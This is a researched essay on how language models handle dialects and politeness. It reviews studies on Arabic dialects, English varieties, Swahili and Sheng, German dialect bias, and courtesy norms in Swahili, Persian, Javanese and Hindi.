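When not told which dialect to use, Fanar almost never answered Egyptian Arabic in Egyptian Arabic, but it could write it when asked. Its score for Saudi Arabic stayed near zero even on request, so it may have trouble writing that dialect.

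Elozeiri and colleagues also steered the models toward dialect by altering their internal activity. They measured how each model's activity differed between dialect sentences and the same sentences in the standard, then added that difference while the model wrote the first thirty tokens of a reply. This produced some dialect even when the prompt was in Modern Standard Arabic. ALLaM needed steering for only ten to twenty tokens before it continued in dialect by itself, which is consistent with the opening largely determining the variety. In one case, steering lowered the average rating from 3.0 to 2.7 out of 5, as Moroccan annotators found Fanar's replies more authentic but less fluent and coherent.

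These results show that when a model answers a dialect prompt in the standard variety, its reply is weak evidence about whether it can write the dialect. They don't show that any model can write good Sheng, because Arabic has far more text than Swahili and both models came from Arabic specialists.

### English and the pull of American spelling

Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, studied English, which has plenty of data. They sent GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, about fifty informal messages in each of ten varieties. They had listed ten distinctive features of each variety, such as the missing article in the Kenyan "All I wish you is happy stay". They counted how many of the features in the messages also appeared in the replies.

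The replies kept 78% of the American features and 72% of the British ones, but 16% of the Indian, 13% of the Nigerian and 10% of the Kenyan ones. The other five varieties, which included Jamaican and Scottish English, kept 2% to 4%. The American figure is somewhat inflated because its list included ordinary grammar, such as the *-s* in "that helps", which almost any reply in standard English will contain. Spelling is a fairer test. Among the British messages, 45% used recognisably British spelling, but only about 5% of the replies did, while American spelling rose from 4% to 33%. The replies shifted to the more common American spelling even though Britain has its own dictionaries, newspapers and schools.

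In a second study, native speakers rated GPT-3.5's replies on five-point scales. On average, they rated replies to the eight less prestigious varieties as 19% more stereotyping, 25% more demeaning and 15% more condescending than replies to American and British English, and they rated the model's comprehension 9% worse. Fleisig and colleagues recruited the raters through an online platform whose users live mainly in Europe and North America, so few of the Kenyan or Nigerian speakers would have been living in Kenya or Nigeria.

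Telling GPT-3.5 to imitate the writer's style increased stereotyping in its replies and reduced comprehension. Given the same instruction, GPT-4 scored 10% higher than GPT-3.5 on comprehension and 6% higher on warmth, but also 18% higher on stereotyping. One Singaporean rater found the "super exaggerated Singlish" in one reply slightly cringeworthy.

OpenAI has replaced both models several times since, and the later evidence is thinner. In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026), a discussion among scholars of English as a world language, one contributor describes asking ChatGPT-4 to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English. The result exaggerated the variety's features. According to Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, it drew heavily on Nigerian Pidgin, which no Nigerian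 academic would use in an abstract. The linguist Christian Mair, who also took part in the discussion, reported that ChatGPT often reverts to American English when he asks for British. These are single users' experiences, but they agree with the raters' complaints of 2024.

### What researchers have measured in Swahili

No published study appears to have tested which variety the leading models of 2026 use to reply to Sheng or Congo Swahili, or how well they write it. Nearly all the Swahili studies test understanding, and they are less conclusive than their summaries suggest.

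For *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP*, researchers used a mobile survey to collect 2,170 free-text answers from Kenyans about their anxiety at the doctor's, their trust in doctors, and their understanding of health information and numbers. Participants also answered ordinary survey questions on the same subjects, which were scored from 0 to 1. The researchers then tested how well nine models could predict these scores from the written answers.

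The models did badly. On one measure, the chance that a model would rank a high scorer above a low scorer (0.5 is guessing), the best results were 0.71 for trust and about 0.6 or less for the other three subjects. In 2021, an older model scored between 0.72 and 0.85 on an English version of the test. The two surveys questioned different people, so language may not account for all of the gap.

The researchers then checked whether errors were larger when an answer contained Sheng, a word from another Kenyan language, a loanword or a mixture of languages. They tested four smaller models, none of them a chatbot, on four subjects, giving sixteen estimates for each feature. Loanwords had a statistically significant effect in fifteen estimates and mixing in thirteen. Sheng had a significant effect in only two, both for anxiety, and those effects were implausibly large, at about 1.4 on a scale from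 0 to 1. The uncertainty around the Sheng estimates was also about twenty times as large as for loanwords, as would be expected if only a handful of answers contained Sheng. The survey questions were in formal Standard Swahili, and people may have answered in it too.

Oketch, Lalor and Abbasi (2025), in *Cultural Artifacts, Tribal Heterogeneity, and Language Models*, report consistent misclassification when such features appear. Their paper is not independent confirmation because they used the same answers. The data support the claim that mixed and borrowed vocabulary is associated with larger errors, but they do not yet support the claim about Sheng.

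People do write Sheng outside surveys. *GENDIS* (2026) found Sheng in 9% of a sample of Kenyan YouTube comments, Swahili in 51%, English in 67% and a mixture of languages in 40%. A small OpenAI model labelled the comments, and spot checks showed that it had trouble telling Swahili from Sheng, so the 9% is a rough estimate. If people write to chatbots the way they comment on videos, a mixture of Swahili and English is the most pressing case, and pure Sheng is a smaller one.

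Other work finds similar weaknesses. In *Sauti Halisi*, O'Brian (2026) describes large gaps in speech recognition and translation for Sheng and for Swahili mixed with English, and is adapting a general model to translate such speech directly into English text. *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2026) tested how well models identify the mood of informal, mixed-language WhatsApp messages from youth health groups in Nairobi. The strongest models gave stable interpretations, while smaller open models were less consistent when a message was ambiguous.

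English may compete with Standard Swahili more strongly than Sheng does. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes joint tests by several countries, in which Kenya's AI safety institute found that many replies to Swahili prompts contained both Swahili and English. The tests treated Swahili as one language, so they cannot show whether any of these replies resembled the way Kenyans mix the two.

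### What models infer about dialect speakers

A model can understand a text in dialect and still draw conclusions about its writer. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) took 350 Wikipedia articles in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, and paired each with a standard German version that a native speaker had checked. They told ten models that writer A wrote one text and writer B the other, then asked them to assign adjectives such as "scholarly" or "illiterate" to one of the two. In a second task, the models wrote short profiles of both writers and recommended, for example, which of them should apply for work as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker.

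Scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0 for no pattern and 1 for a perfect match with the stereotype. On the "uneducated" trait, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 with the adjectives and 0.91 with the jobs, which means it gave the dialect writer the job associated with less education more than 95% of the time. Naming the dialect usually produced more bias than showing a text in it. Unfamiliar spelling alone does not explain the bias, because standard texts with half of their words scrambled generally produced less bias than the dialect texts.

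Both tasks make the model choose between two people, which can turn a slight bias into a near-perfect score, much as sampling at a low temperature does. The scores therefore show the direction of the bias better than its strength. That direction was the same in all seven dialects and, for nearly every trait, in all ten models.

Another model can judge answers during post-training. If that model associates Bavarian with a lack of education, it might also give lower scores to answers written in Bavarian, which could push the trained model toward a different default. Bui and colleagues did not test models as judges of answers, and there is no equivalent study for Swahili, so this is only a plausible explanation.

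### The raters' own register

Human raters also have ideas about good writing, which their instructions narrow. Ugwuanyi argues that annotators usually have to put correctness and consistency first, which favours standard English whatever they speak at home. He cites interviews with annotators in six countries, including Kenya and Nigeria, who felt constrained by quality rules based on Western norms.

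A popular theory holds that the raters changed the model's English instead. ChatGPT became known in 2024 for overusing "delve". Alex Hern suggested in *The Guardian* that the habit came from African workers who had helped to train it, since the word was more common in Nigerian business English than in Britain or America. A few days earlier, the American investor Paul Graham had written that "delve" in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had produced it. Many Nigerians answered that they had learned such words at school. Kenyans debated in 2025 whether the formal English of their schools, or the Kenyans who labelled data for AI companies, had influenced chatbot English.

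Ugwuanyi checked the theory against a large collection of online news. Between 2018 and 2022, "delve into" appeared about 1.5 to 1.7 times per million words. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the rate was 4.7. The phrase was most frequent in Asian countries such as Malaysia and India, and Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top. This counts against treating the word as distinctively Nigerian. It doesn't quite refute Hern, because he compared Nigeria only with Britain and America, and because he was writing about business English, and news is weak evidence about that.

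How much annotators influence a model's style depends on the work they do. Annotators who write example answers pass on their own vocabulary directly. Those who choose between two answers can only reinforce styles the model already produces, and those who label harmful text have hardly any influence on style. AI companies rarely publish which annotators did which job, so a country's share of the workforce is poor evidence of its influence on the model's writing.

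Kenyan pupils and chatbots could also have developed a similar style independently, because both learned from similar texts. One person who replied to Graham pointed out that people who learn English mainly from books use "written-first" words. Language models also learn from written text, much of it formal. Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing the same model before and after post-training. If the formal style is already there before post-training, the raters did not create it, although they may have strengthened it.

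The same reasoning applies to Swahili. Raters who share the Kenyatta University students' admiration for coastal Swahili may well choose the answer that sounds less like their own speech when asked which of two is better Swahili. They might choose differently if asked which answer a friend would send. The wording of the question could therefore matter as much as who the raters are.

### What it costs to change the default

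The Berkeley group behind the English study has also set out what is at stake. Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2024), in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, a position paper they revised in 2025, list five open problems:

- Writing the standard by default suggests that it is the correct way to communicate.
- Speakers of other varieties get worse service, and may switch to the standard to avoid it.
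- Writing in other varieties can produce stereotypes of them.
- Even an accurate imitation can be a form of appropriation, or help outsiders to pose as members of a community in order to manipulate it.
- Preventing a model from writing other varieties shuts out the speakers who want them and helps to erase the varieties.

A developer who lets a model write Sheng risks caricature or impersonation, but one who blocks it denies Sheng speakers a model that writes in their own variety, which speakers of the standard take for granted. Improving the model's understanding of Sheng carries none of these risks, so it is the easiest improvement to justify.

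Smith and colleagues use the term "standard AI-generated language ideology" for the way AI-generated text treats Standard American English as the default and reinforces the belief that it is the most appropriate English. The claim that it is the default is well supported, at least for 2024 models, but they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how this affects the way speakers of other varieties see their own speech. Most Kenyans already learn in school that Standard Swahili is the correct form, so a chatbot's additional effect could be small.

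### Does scale solve the problem?

Failures to understand a variety are largely a problem of small or old models, and should mostly disappear as models get larger. GPT-4 understood non-standard English better than GPT-3.5, and the strongest models were the most consistent at understanding the Nairobi WhatsApp messages. Size is a less reliable guide among compact models. NileAGI tested eight of them on Swahili school material and found that size was a poor way to choose between them.

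Models have also become better at writing in dialects, but less evenly. GPT-4o could produce Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic at an English speaker's request when smaller models could not. GPT-4 imitated varieties of English better, but with more stereotyping. Larger models were also still prejudiced. When Bui and colleagues compared larger and smaller versions of the same models in German, the larger version was more biased in all 22 significant comparisons that combined dialect texts with decisions.

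Model size is the weakest explanation for which variety becomes the default. A larger model predicts its corpus more accurately, so if the corpus is split 91 to 9 between two varieties, it will predict roughly the same split. Sampling and raters then increase the majority's share. A larger model should also be better at recognising that a prompt is in Sheng, which would help if its training included people answering Sheng in Sheng. But if nearly all its example answers are in the standard variety, it will also learn more reliably to answer in the standard. English is becoming more uniform and more varied at the same time, which Mair calls a "standardisation paradox". Chatbots fit this pattern in that they can read many varieties but write mostly in one.

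Developers can change which variety a model replies in without using a larger model, by adding an instruction or a few example exchanges, as the Arabic studies did. Researchers could test Swahili the same way. They would write matching requests in Standard Swahili, Sheng and Congo Swahili, and send each to a model with no instruction, with an instruction to reply in the user's variety, and with five example exchanges. Speakers of each variety would then rate whether the reply understood the request, was in their variety and sounded like a person. If an instruction were enough to produce good Sheng, the model's default would be the problem. If the replies were still poor after five examples, the model would probably need more Sheng training data.

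## Whose politeness the model learns

People who speak the same language can disagree about what is rude. Elderly people in Zanzibar expect a greeting that sounds old-fashioned in Kisangani, a Congolese city whose Swahili has absorbed a good deal of Lingala. Couples in Mombasa say *tafadhali* ("please") when asking each other for a glass of water, but anyone who says it in Kisangani sounds like an outsider. Knowing which variety a chatbot writes in therefore doesn't settle how it should greet someone, give advice or take a compliment.

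### Face

Linguists often explain politeness with the theory in Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's *Politeness* (1987). It starts from *face*, the public self-image that a person wants others to respect. Negative face is the wish to act without interference, and positive face is the wish for approval. Brown and Levinson call anything that puts either at risk a *face-threatening act*. An order or a reminder threatens the hearer's negative face, and criticism threatens their positive face. Speakers can also threaten their own face, for instance by apologising.

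Polite wording softens these threats. Negative politeness gives the hearer room to refuse, through indirect questions, apologies and deference. Positive politeness stresses closeness, through jokes, nicknames and agreement. In the theory, the amount of softening depends on the weight of the act:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how big an imposition the act is in that culture. Asking an employer for a raise weighs far more than asking a sister for the salt. Nobody measures these in units, but the formula lists what a speaker has to know before choosing words. A chatbot talking to a stranger can only guess at D and P.

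The formula also covers only the speaker and the hearer, which is a problem for Swahili. *Covering one's social back* (Yahya-Othman 1994) describes strategies that protect the face of third parties. Nassenstein, who compares Yahya-Othman's findings from Zanzibar with his own from Kisangani, explains that on the coast a person who loses face shames the whole group. One of her examples is *kusutwa*, in which witnesses publicly accuse someone of lying after they spread gossip without naming a source. The accusation can damage the person's reputation for a long time.

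A similar argument comes from Nairobi. In *Politeness Phenomena*, Habwe (2010) notes that speakers use respectful titles for people who cannot hear them. They send greetings to "the teacher" rather than using a name, and they refer to the dead as *marehemu*, "the late". Since the dead take no part in the conversation, he concludes that the demand for respect comes from society.

The example of the dead is weaker evidence against Brown and Levinson than it seems, because their relatives may be listening, and Habwe says the title protects the relatives too. Yahya-Othman's cases are harder for the theory to explain, since W has no term for a bystander. But one could add such a term and keep the rest of the theory, and Habwe accepts that honorifics serve individuals as well as the group. For a chatbot, bystanders matter most when a user reads a reply aloud at home or asks for help with a message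 to a family group.

### How Swahili marks respect

The best-known mark of respect is the greeting *shikamoo*, which a younger person says to an older one, who answers *marahaba*. Marten and Kula, in *Expressing politeness and respect in Bantu languages*, trace *shikamoo* to a phrase meaning "I hold your feet". *Marahaba* comes from Arabic, where both sides can say it, but in Swahili only the senior person does. The pair shows who ranks higher, unlike the less formal *habari yako* ("your news?").

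Greetings matter enough that people can be rude by altering them. Yahya-Othman (1995), in *Aren't you going to greet me?*, analyses how people are impolite by upsetting the usual routine. In Mombasa, a young person who neglects to greet an elder may be told *shika adabu*, "learn some manners".

Speakers also express much of their politeness through titles and kin terms. *Mzee*, "elder", suits an older man, and *mwalimu*, "teacher", can go before a name or replace it. *Ndugu*, "brother" or "sibling", has become a general polite form of address. Speakers also use the words for father, mother, aunt and in-law for people outside the family.

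Many related languages also show respect through grammar, by addressing one person in the plural. In Bemba, a language of Zambia, a polite "how are you?" is *Muli shani?*, with a plural prefix, while an older speaker might say *Uli shani?* to a child. Marten and Kula found this use of the plural in 18 of the 33 Bantu languages they checked. Swahili was among the 14 without it.

Missing marks of respect are hard to spot in Swahili text because a paragraph can leave them all out and still be grammatical. A reviewer who checks only for errors would pass such a paragraph. In Hindi, by contrast, a writer has to choose between a respectful and a plain verb in nearly every sentence about another person.

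In Swahili, "Tidy the house!" can be the bare command *Tengeneza nyumba!* or the subjunctive *Utengeneze nyumba*, which is closer to "you might tidy the house". Coastal speakers hear the subjunctive as more polite, and they can soften a request further with a verb such as *naomba*, "I ask".

Zofia Podobinska's 2002 study of coastal Swahili recorded how people make requests in twelve situations. Nassenstein put the same situations to speakers of Kivu and Kisangani Swahili. The table gives four of the situations, with the Congolese answers in English.

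| Situation | Coast, commonest form | Kivu | Kisangani |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker asks employer for a raise | Verb of asking, 81% | "Boss, I wanted to ask you to see about my salary" | "Big man, I want you to raise my money" |
| Student asks teacher for more time | Verb of asking, 88% | "Help me and extend the time" | "Give me time to write, I haven't finished" |
| Mother asks daughter to tidy up | Command or subjunctive, 69% | "Hurry and tidy the house" | "Tidy the house!" |
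| Policeman tells driver to move a car | Command or subjunctive, 90% | "Park your car properly!" | "Move your car, you've parked it badly!" |

On the coast, in Kivu and in Kisangani, people are blunt with those below them, and Nassenstein describes Swahili generally as a language of direct requests. The varieties differ more when the speaker has less power than the listener. Coastal speakers then usually say that they are asking, Kivu speakers often say "help me", and Kisangani speakers often simply state the request. Kisangani speakers also give instructions in the future tense, as in "you will bring juice". This matches a Lingala habit and sounds impolite to speakers of other varieties.

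The comparison is between percentages from a survey and the answers of two people from Kisangani. Nassenstein writes that Kisangani speakers do not use "help me" to soften requests, yet one of the two used it to ask for lecture notes and again to ask for a lift. The direction of the difference is believable, since Kivu speakers also describe Kisangani Swahili as less polite, but its size is unknown.

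### Nairobi and Mombasa

Habwe, who lives in Nairobi, disagrees with the popular opinion that people there are rude. He spent six months observing how residents use Standard Swahili and listed about fifty common honorifics, most of them titles from work, politics or religion. Hardly any come from low-paid jobs, so a cook gets no respectful title for her work but may get one as somebody's mother.

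Nairobi speakers may also address people by a title above their own, calling a nurse *daktari* ("doctor"), a lecturer *profesa* or an assistant minister *waziri* ("minister"). Everybody knows that the title is too high, and the exaggeration is meant as a courtesy. A patient might call a medical chatbot *daktari* in the same spirit. The chatbot should still make clear that it is not a doctor, but a stiff correction would treat good manners as a mistake.

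The same word can be respectful or silly depending on who says it. *Bwana*, "sir", shows respect when a clerk says it to a manager, but among boys of the same age it has little effect or sounds comical. Titles can also be political. During Daniel arap Moi's presidency, Kenyan politicians showed loyalty by giving him many honorifics, including *mtukufu*, a word traditionally reserved for God. Tanzania's socialist government preferred *ndugu* for everyone, until members of parliament asked for something grander, like the *mheshimiwa* ("honourable") of their Kenyan counterparts. Both countries use Standard Swahili, so the standard did not determine which titles they used.

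The study has no counts, and Habwe calls for a larger sample that includes native speakers. The study is good evidence that these forms exist in Nairobi, but weaker evidence of how often people use them. It leaves out Sheng, whose speakers may well have different ideas of respect.

Even spouses address each other differently in Mombasa and Nairobi. In Nairobi, *baba Kamau*, "father of Kamau", is a respectful way to address or refer to a parent. Habwe and Timammy, who studied three Mombasa families, report that a husband there is not supposed to call his wife "mother of so-and-so", as upcountry husbands do. He says *mke wangu*, "my wife". Spouses in Mombasa also avoid *mzee*, in case it suggests that the other is old, whereas a Nairobi wife may use it fondly of her husband. A chatbot could therefore write a husband's thank-you note in correct Standard Swahili that would please a wife in one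 city but offend a wife in the other.

When a Mombasa husband complimented his wife by saying that she would manage the family's money better than he could, she answered *Kweli?* ("Really?"). Habwe and Timammy read this as modesty, because thanking him would have meant accepting the praise.

They also found that the duty to be polite falls more heavily on wives than on husbands. Yahya-Othman, writing about Swahili women, describes respect as reciprocal but says that girls learn early to show it, particularly to men. Both accounts describe what people expect, and a developer who wanted a model with coastal manners would have to decide whether to copy these unequal expectations too.

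### Kisangani

Kisangani lies between the Swahili-speaking east of the Congo and the Lingala-speaking west. Nassenstein attributes much of the difference between politeness there and on the coast to Lingala, which leans towards positive politeness, while Swahili leans towards negative politeness. Many people in the city speak both languages and know that each has its own manners. His evidence comes from interviews in 2014 and 2015, mostly in Kampala rather than the Congo, so it records what people say about their manners more than what they do at home.

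His interviewees do not use *shikamoo*, which they find exaggerated and old-fashioned and associate with Islam. A person who says *tafadhali* can expect to be told that they must come from Kivu. *Pole*, the coastal expression of sympathy, is rare, and people use it mainly for condolences and tiring journeys. They also put few titles before names, mainly *muzee* and *mwalimu*.

Family life can be very informal. A young man may greet his grandfather by promising to punch him, and the grandfather laughs and dares him to try. Nassenstein calls this unthinkable in Goma or on the Tanzanian coast. Yet the city also has firm rules. Young people who pass an elder without a greeting are told that they have no manners, and someone who swears in the street may be told that they are shaming their family.

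Speakers on the coast and in Kisangani also criticise people differently. On the coast, a speaker who wants to correct someone in front of elders may address the complaint to a third person. The culprit understands but pretends not to have heard. In Kisangani, the speaker may criticise the culprit directly, and the third person then steps in to calm things down. People there also use hints, which they call *libangá*, Lingala for "stone". One man warned a drunken companion by telling a sober one that drinking too much palm wine is bad.

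Kisangani has no single style of politeness either. Students, elders and educated people tend to follow the usage of Goma and Bukavu, while many young and poorer people follow Kinshasa's. Kivu and Kisangani Swahili are both varieties of Congo Swahili, but they differ in their use of "please", so a chatbot that switched from Standard to Congo Swahili would still have to choose between them.

### A fever in three places

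Someone might type *Nina homa kwa siku tatu. Nifanye nini?* ("I have had a fever for three days. What should I do?") to a chatbot, with no age, place or greeting. If the chatbot recommends a clinic, it has to word that advice somehow. None of these studies deals with chatbots, so applying the norms they describe to one is an inference.

A younger speaker advising a seventy-year-old in Zanzibar would open with *shikamoo*, express sympathy with *pole* and soften the advice. A seventeen-year-old, however, is expected to say *shikamoo* to an older adviser, so a chatbot that says it first reverses their ranks. Nobody has settled whether a chatbot counts as older or younger than its user. Answering a user's *shikamoo* is also difficult, because the proper reply, *marahaba*, claims seniority.

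In Nairobi, an older user might expect to be called *mzee* or *mama*, and a plain first name could seem disrespectful. A chatbot could add *pole* and *tafadhali*, which Habwe heard in Nairobi. To a teenager, a title such as *bwana* could sound like a joke.

In Kisangani, *Mama, habari yako?* or *Baba, habari yako?* would be a suitable greeting for someone of the speaker's parents' generation, and a direct recommendation would be acceptable. *Shikamoo*, *pole* and *tafadhali* would all be out of place in a reply.

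No single wording suits all these people. Opening with *shikamoo* is wrong for the young Zanzibari and odd in Kisangani, but the old Zanzibari expects it from younger people. The best compromise is probably *habari* followed by advice in the subjunctive, which is neutral in Kisangani and only slightly too casual for an elder on the coast.

Most people with a fever will care more about the advice than the greeting, and many may not expect a machine to know their age. Follow-up questions are riskier because speakers on the coast and in Kisangani both avoid embarrassing topics in front of elders, so a blunt question about sex or pregnancy could cause trouble if relatives share the phone. A chatbot can reduce these errors by using clues in the message, such as a Congolese prefix, or by asking how the user wants to be addressed.

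### How models handle ritual courtesy

Tests in Persian, Javanese, Hindi and Bengali show how models have handled similar rules. The tests used models from 2024, which developers have since replaced, so the size of the failures is out of date. The kind of mistake the models made and what reduced it are still useful to know.

#### Persian taarof

*Taarof* is a Persian system of ritual offers and refusals. An Iranian taxi driver may say "Be my guest this time", and the passenger should insist on paying. For *We Politely Insist* (2025), Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues wrote 450 role-play scenarios based on academic and cultural descriptions of taarof, with GPT-4 supplying variations. Taarof is expected in 70% of the scenarios and out of place in the rest. Five models replied to each scenario, and GPT-4 judged whether the replies matched the expected behaviour. Its verdicts agreed with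 human ones in 94% of a sample of 50.

The researchers also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people. The table shows the percentage of acceptable replies when everyone responded to English-language scenarios set in Iran.

| Who replied | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
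| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as non-Iranians and were courteous by general standards. Software for detecting politeness rated 84.5% of replies from Meta's small Llama 3 model as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of its replies met Persian expectations in situations that called for taarof. The models typically erred by accepting an offer at once or by thanking someone for a compliment instead of playing it down, much as a chatbot might say "thank you" where the Mombasa wife said *Kweli?*.

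Translating the scenarios into Persian raised every model's score. DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o gained 33 points. The Persian prompts evidently brought out some knowledge of Persian manners that the English prompts had not. More Persian text in training did not have the same effect. Dorna, a version of Llama 3 further trained on Persian, scored 40.7% in English and gained only 11 points from Persian prompts, slightly less than Llama 3 did.

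Direct teaching worked better. Twelve examples in the prompt raised Llama 3's score from 37.2% to 57.6% on a separate set of test scenarios. Training on 532 examples with preferred and rejected replies raised it to 79.5%, close to the native speakers' score. The test scenarios covered the same topics as the training ones, so the result shows that the model learned the rules of the test. Real taarof also takes several turns of refusing and insisting, but the test stopped after one.

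Models sometimes gave the correct reply for reasons other than the custom. They justified some polite offers by saying that men should pay or that a woman should not stay alone, although the taarof rule in those scenarios was the same for both sexes. GPT-4o met expectations 43.6% of the time when the user was a woman and 30.9% when the user was a man.

#### Javanese speech levels

Javanese, with more than 98 million speakers in Indonesia, has different words for addressing people of different rank. It has four main speech levels, from *Ngoko*, for equals and juniors, through *Ngoko Alus* and *Krama* to *Krama Alus*, for people of much higher status. A student should address a teacher in Krama Alus, and the teacher may answer in Ngoko. *LoraxBench* (2025), a set of tests for Indonesian languages, separates formal from casual Javanese, Sundanese and Madurese because the wrong register can sound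 impolite or awkward.

Farhansyah, Darmawan and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems in Javanese?*, collected 4,024 sentences labelled by politeness level. GPT-4o identified the right level for 53.5% of them. It recognised 91% of the sentences in Ngoko, the least polite level, and 82% of those in Krama Alus, the most polite. Of the two levels in between, it recognised only 26% of the Krama sentences and none of the Ngoko Alus ones. A much smaller model they trained on the labelled sentences reached 95.7%.

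They then described 160 situations, each with two speakers of stated rank, and asked seven models to write one line for each speaker. The first speaker's line had the right level in 41% to 49% of cases and the second speaker's in 55% to 60%. Adding a guide to the levels did not consistently help. The models wrote mostly in Ngoko, which would be rude from a student to a teacher.

Farhansyah and colleagues blame the training text, since most existing Javanese collections are largely Ngoko. It is plausible that the most common form becomes the default, but they did not test this by training a model on balanced text. If they are right, a Swahili model might make the opposite mistake and be too formal with friends rather than too familiar with teachers, because Swahili collections lean towards news, scripture and official prose.

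The labelled sentences came from a dictionary and three books on Javanese etiquette, and the researchers left out regional dialects. The test therefore measures agreement with the manners prescribed in reference books. Teachers of Swahili could easily build a similar test from schoolbooks, and it would mark the way people in Kisangani show politeness as wrong.

#### Hindi and Bengali

Hindi and Bengali require writers to choose between respectful and plain forms when they mention a third person. English does not, so respect may be lost in translation from English. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with 10,000 Wikipedia articles in each language. In one task the models wrote a short paragraph directly in Hindi or Bengali, and in another they wrote it in English and then translated it.

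Respectful forms appeared in 86.6% of the Bengali articles and 77.9% of the Hindi ones. GPT-4o used them 56.1% of the time when it translated its own English paragraphs about named people into Hindi. The paper swaps the Bengali and Hindi figures in a later passage, but GPT-4o's rate is lower than both.

Translation preserved some distinctions, though. GPT-4o's Hindi translations followed Wikipedia quite closely in whom they treated with respect, such as gods and famous people. Removing the names made its choices less sensitive to fame and gender. Wikipedia is a doubtful model of politeness, since its Hindi articles use respectful forms for men more often than for women, and native speakers the researchers consulted disagreed about the same people.

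### English manners and the wrong Swahili manners

A Swahili chatbot could be impolite for two reasons. It might follow English manners while speaking Swahili, for example by skipping the greeting, using no title and thanking the user for praise. Or it might apply real Swahili manners learned from one community to another, for example by saying *shikamoo* in Kisangani.

The tests mainly support the worry that models learn English manners. The Persian results are the clearest evidence, because the same replies passed a general politeness check and failed the Persian one. The Hindi translations also support it, with more exceptions. The Javanese mistakes have less to do with English, since the models used a genuine Javanese speech level with the wrong person.

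None of these tests compared two communities that share a language, so they don't measure how often a model uses one community's manners with another. The evidence on this comes from fieldwork in Nairobi, Mombasa and Kisangani, which shows that a chatbot with one fixed set of manners must use the wrong ones with some people, but not how much those people would mind.

The fieldwork also suggests that choosing a variety of Swahili is not enough to determine which manners a model learns. Speakers of Standard Swahili in Kenya and Tanzania have used different titles, and speakers of Congo Swahili disagree about greetings and commands. Prompting in Persian made models behave more like Persians, which is evidence that language has some influence. A Swahili prompt may likewise bring out some Swahili courtesy, but the result would depend on whose courtesy was in the training text.

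Researchers could tell the two failures apart by showing the same chatbot replies to older and younger people in Zanzibar, Nairobi and Kisangani. If raters in all three places found a reply cold for the same reason, such as a missing greeting, the likely cause would be English manners. If raters in Zanzibar approved of a reply that the others found strange, the model would have learned coastal manners. The raters' ages matter because a greeting like *shikamoo* can be right for a grandmother but wrong for her grandson.

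The Persian experiment suggests that a few hundred examples can correct how a model handles politeness, so whoever writes them has great influence. Gohari Sadr and colleagues had five native speakers review their scenarios. A Swahili team that worked from Habwe's list would teach a chatbot some fifty Nairobi honorifics, most of which would be of little use to someone in Kisangani.

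## Whether a dialect carries its speakers' values

Suppose a trader in Bukavu asks a chatbot, in Swahili, whether she should report a cousin who takes bribes. The answer has to weigh family against the law, and its Swahili will probably be the standard of Tanzania and Kenya. One argument concludes that its values will be Tanzanian or Kenyan too, because the model learned both from the same texts:

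1. The Swahili in a model's corpus comes disproportionately from some communities.
2. Those communities' texts express their values.
3. A model takes on the values of the text it learned in a language.
4. People who use the model in Swahili therefore meet those communities' values.

Values here are what a person or text treats as right, or puts first when two good things conflict. Researchers measure them through survey answers, choices in moral dilemmas, or the side a supposedly neutral article favors.

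The claim about the corpus is the best supported of the four. News sites, ministries and religious translators wrote much of the Swahili that developers can collect. For Congo Swahili, nearly all the open text that Öktem and colleagues found came from one set of Jehovah's Witness translations.

### Do texts express their community's values?

People have used Standard Swahili to express very different beliefs. Robinson describes how the Anglican mission in Zanzibar printed hymns, parables and parts of the Gospels in the dialect that became the standard. In 1967 Nyerere's party used the standard for the Arusha Declaration, its programme of socialism and self-reliance. Two years later the Zanzibari scholar Abdullah Saleh al-Farsy published his Swahili translation of the Qur'an. A model trained on all three would be exposed to Christian, socialist and Muslim ideas of a good life in much the same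 grammar. The fact that a page is in Standard Swahili is therefore very weak evidence of the values it expresses.

It is also unclear whose values "Swahili values" would be. Robinson notes that people have at various times used the word "Swahili" for the people of the coast, slave traders, Muslim soldiers and people with enslaved ancestors.

The people who produce a text also do not always share its views. Owen Makanyassa, the freed slave who ran the mission's printing office, set hymns and Gospels in type, but the mission never asked him to write anything for the press. Translators who put English health leaflets or wire stories into Swahili similarly pass on the judgements of whoever wrote the English, and translations make up a good part of the Swahili record.

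Laws can also make a language's texts differ from its speakers' opinions. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training a multilingual model, argues for extra filtering of Russian web pages. Russia's restrictions on "LGBT propaganda", expanded in 2023, effectively make it a crime to contradict the state's position in public. Russian pages on the subject therefore tend to give one view and are poor evidence of what Russians think.

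Register is a better guide to values than dialect because it reflects the situation in which people speak or write, which usually has a purpose. Preachers use sermons to promote their faith, and government newspapers generally support the government. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured the share of the FineWeb collections that comes from state media by matching page addresses to a database of outlets. It was 17.8% for Uyghur, 7.0% for Hausa and 6.5% for Amharic. Swahili is not among the fourteen languages with the highest shares, so state media probably supply no more than about 5% of its web text.

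Even register is only a partial guide to a page's values. More than half of the Uyghur state-media pages come from outlets whose editors a government controls, but only 2.7% of the Hausa ones do. Most of the rest come from broadcasters with editorial independence. Russian and Ukrainian state media both use the register of news but frame Crimea in opposite ways, and a sermon may be Christian or Muslim. Publisher and register together would be a far better guide to a page's values than its dialect is. A developer could work out the publisher from the page's web address, which web datasets usually record.

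### Three ways values could reach a Swahili answer

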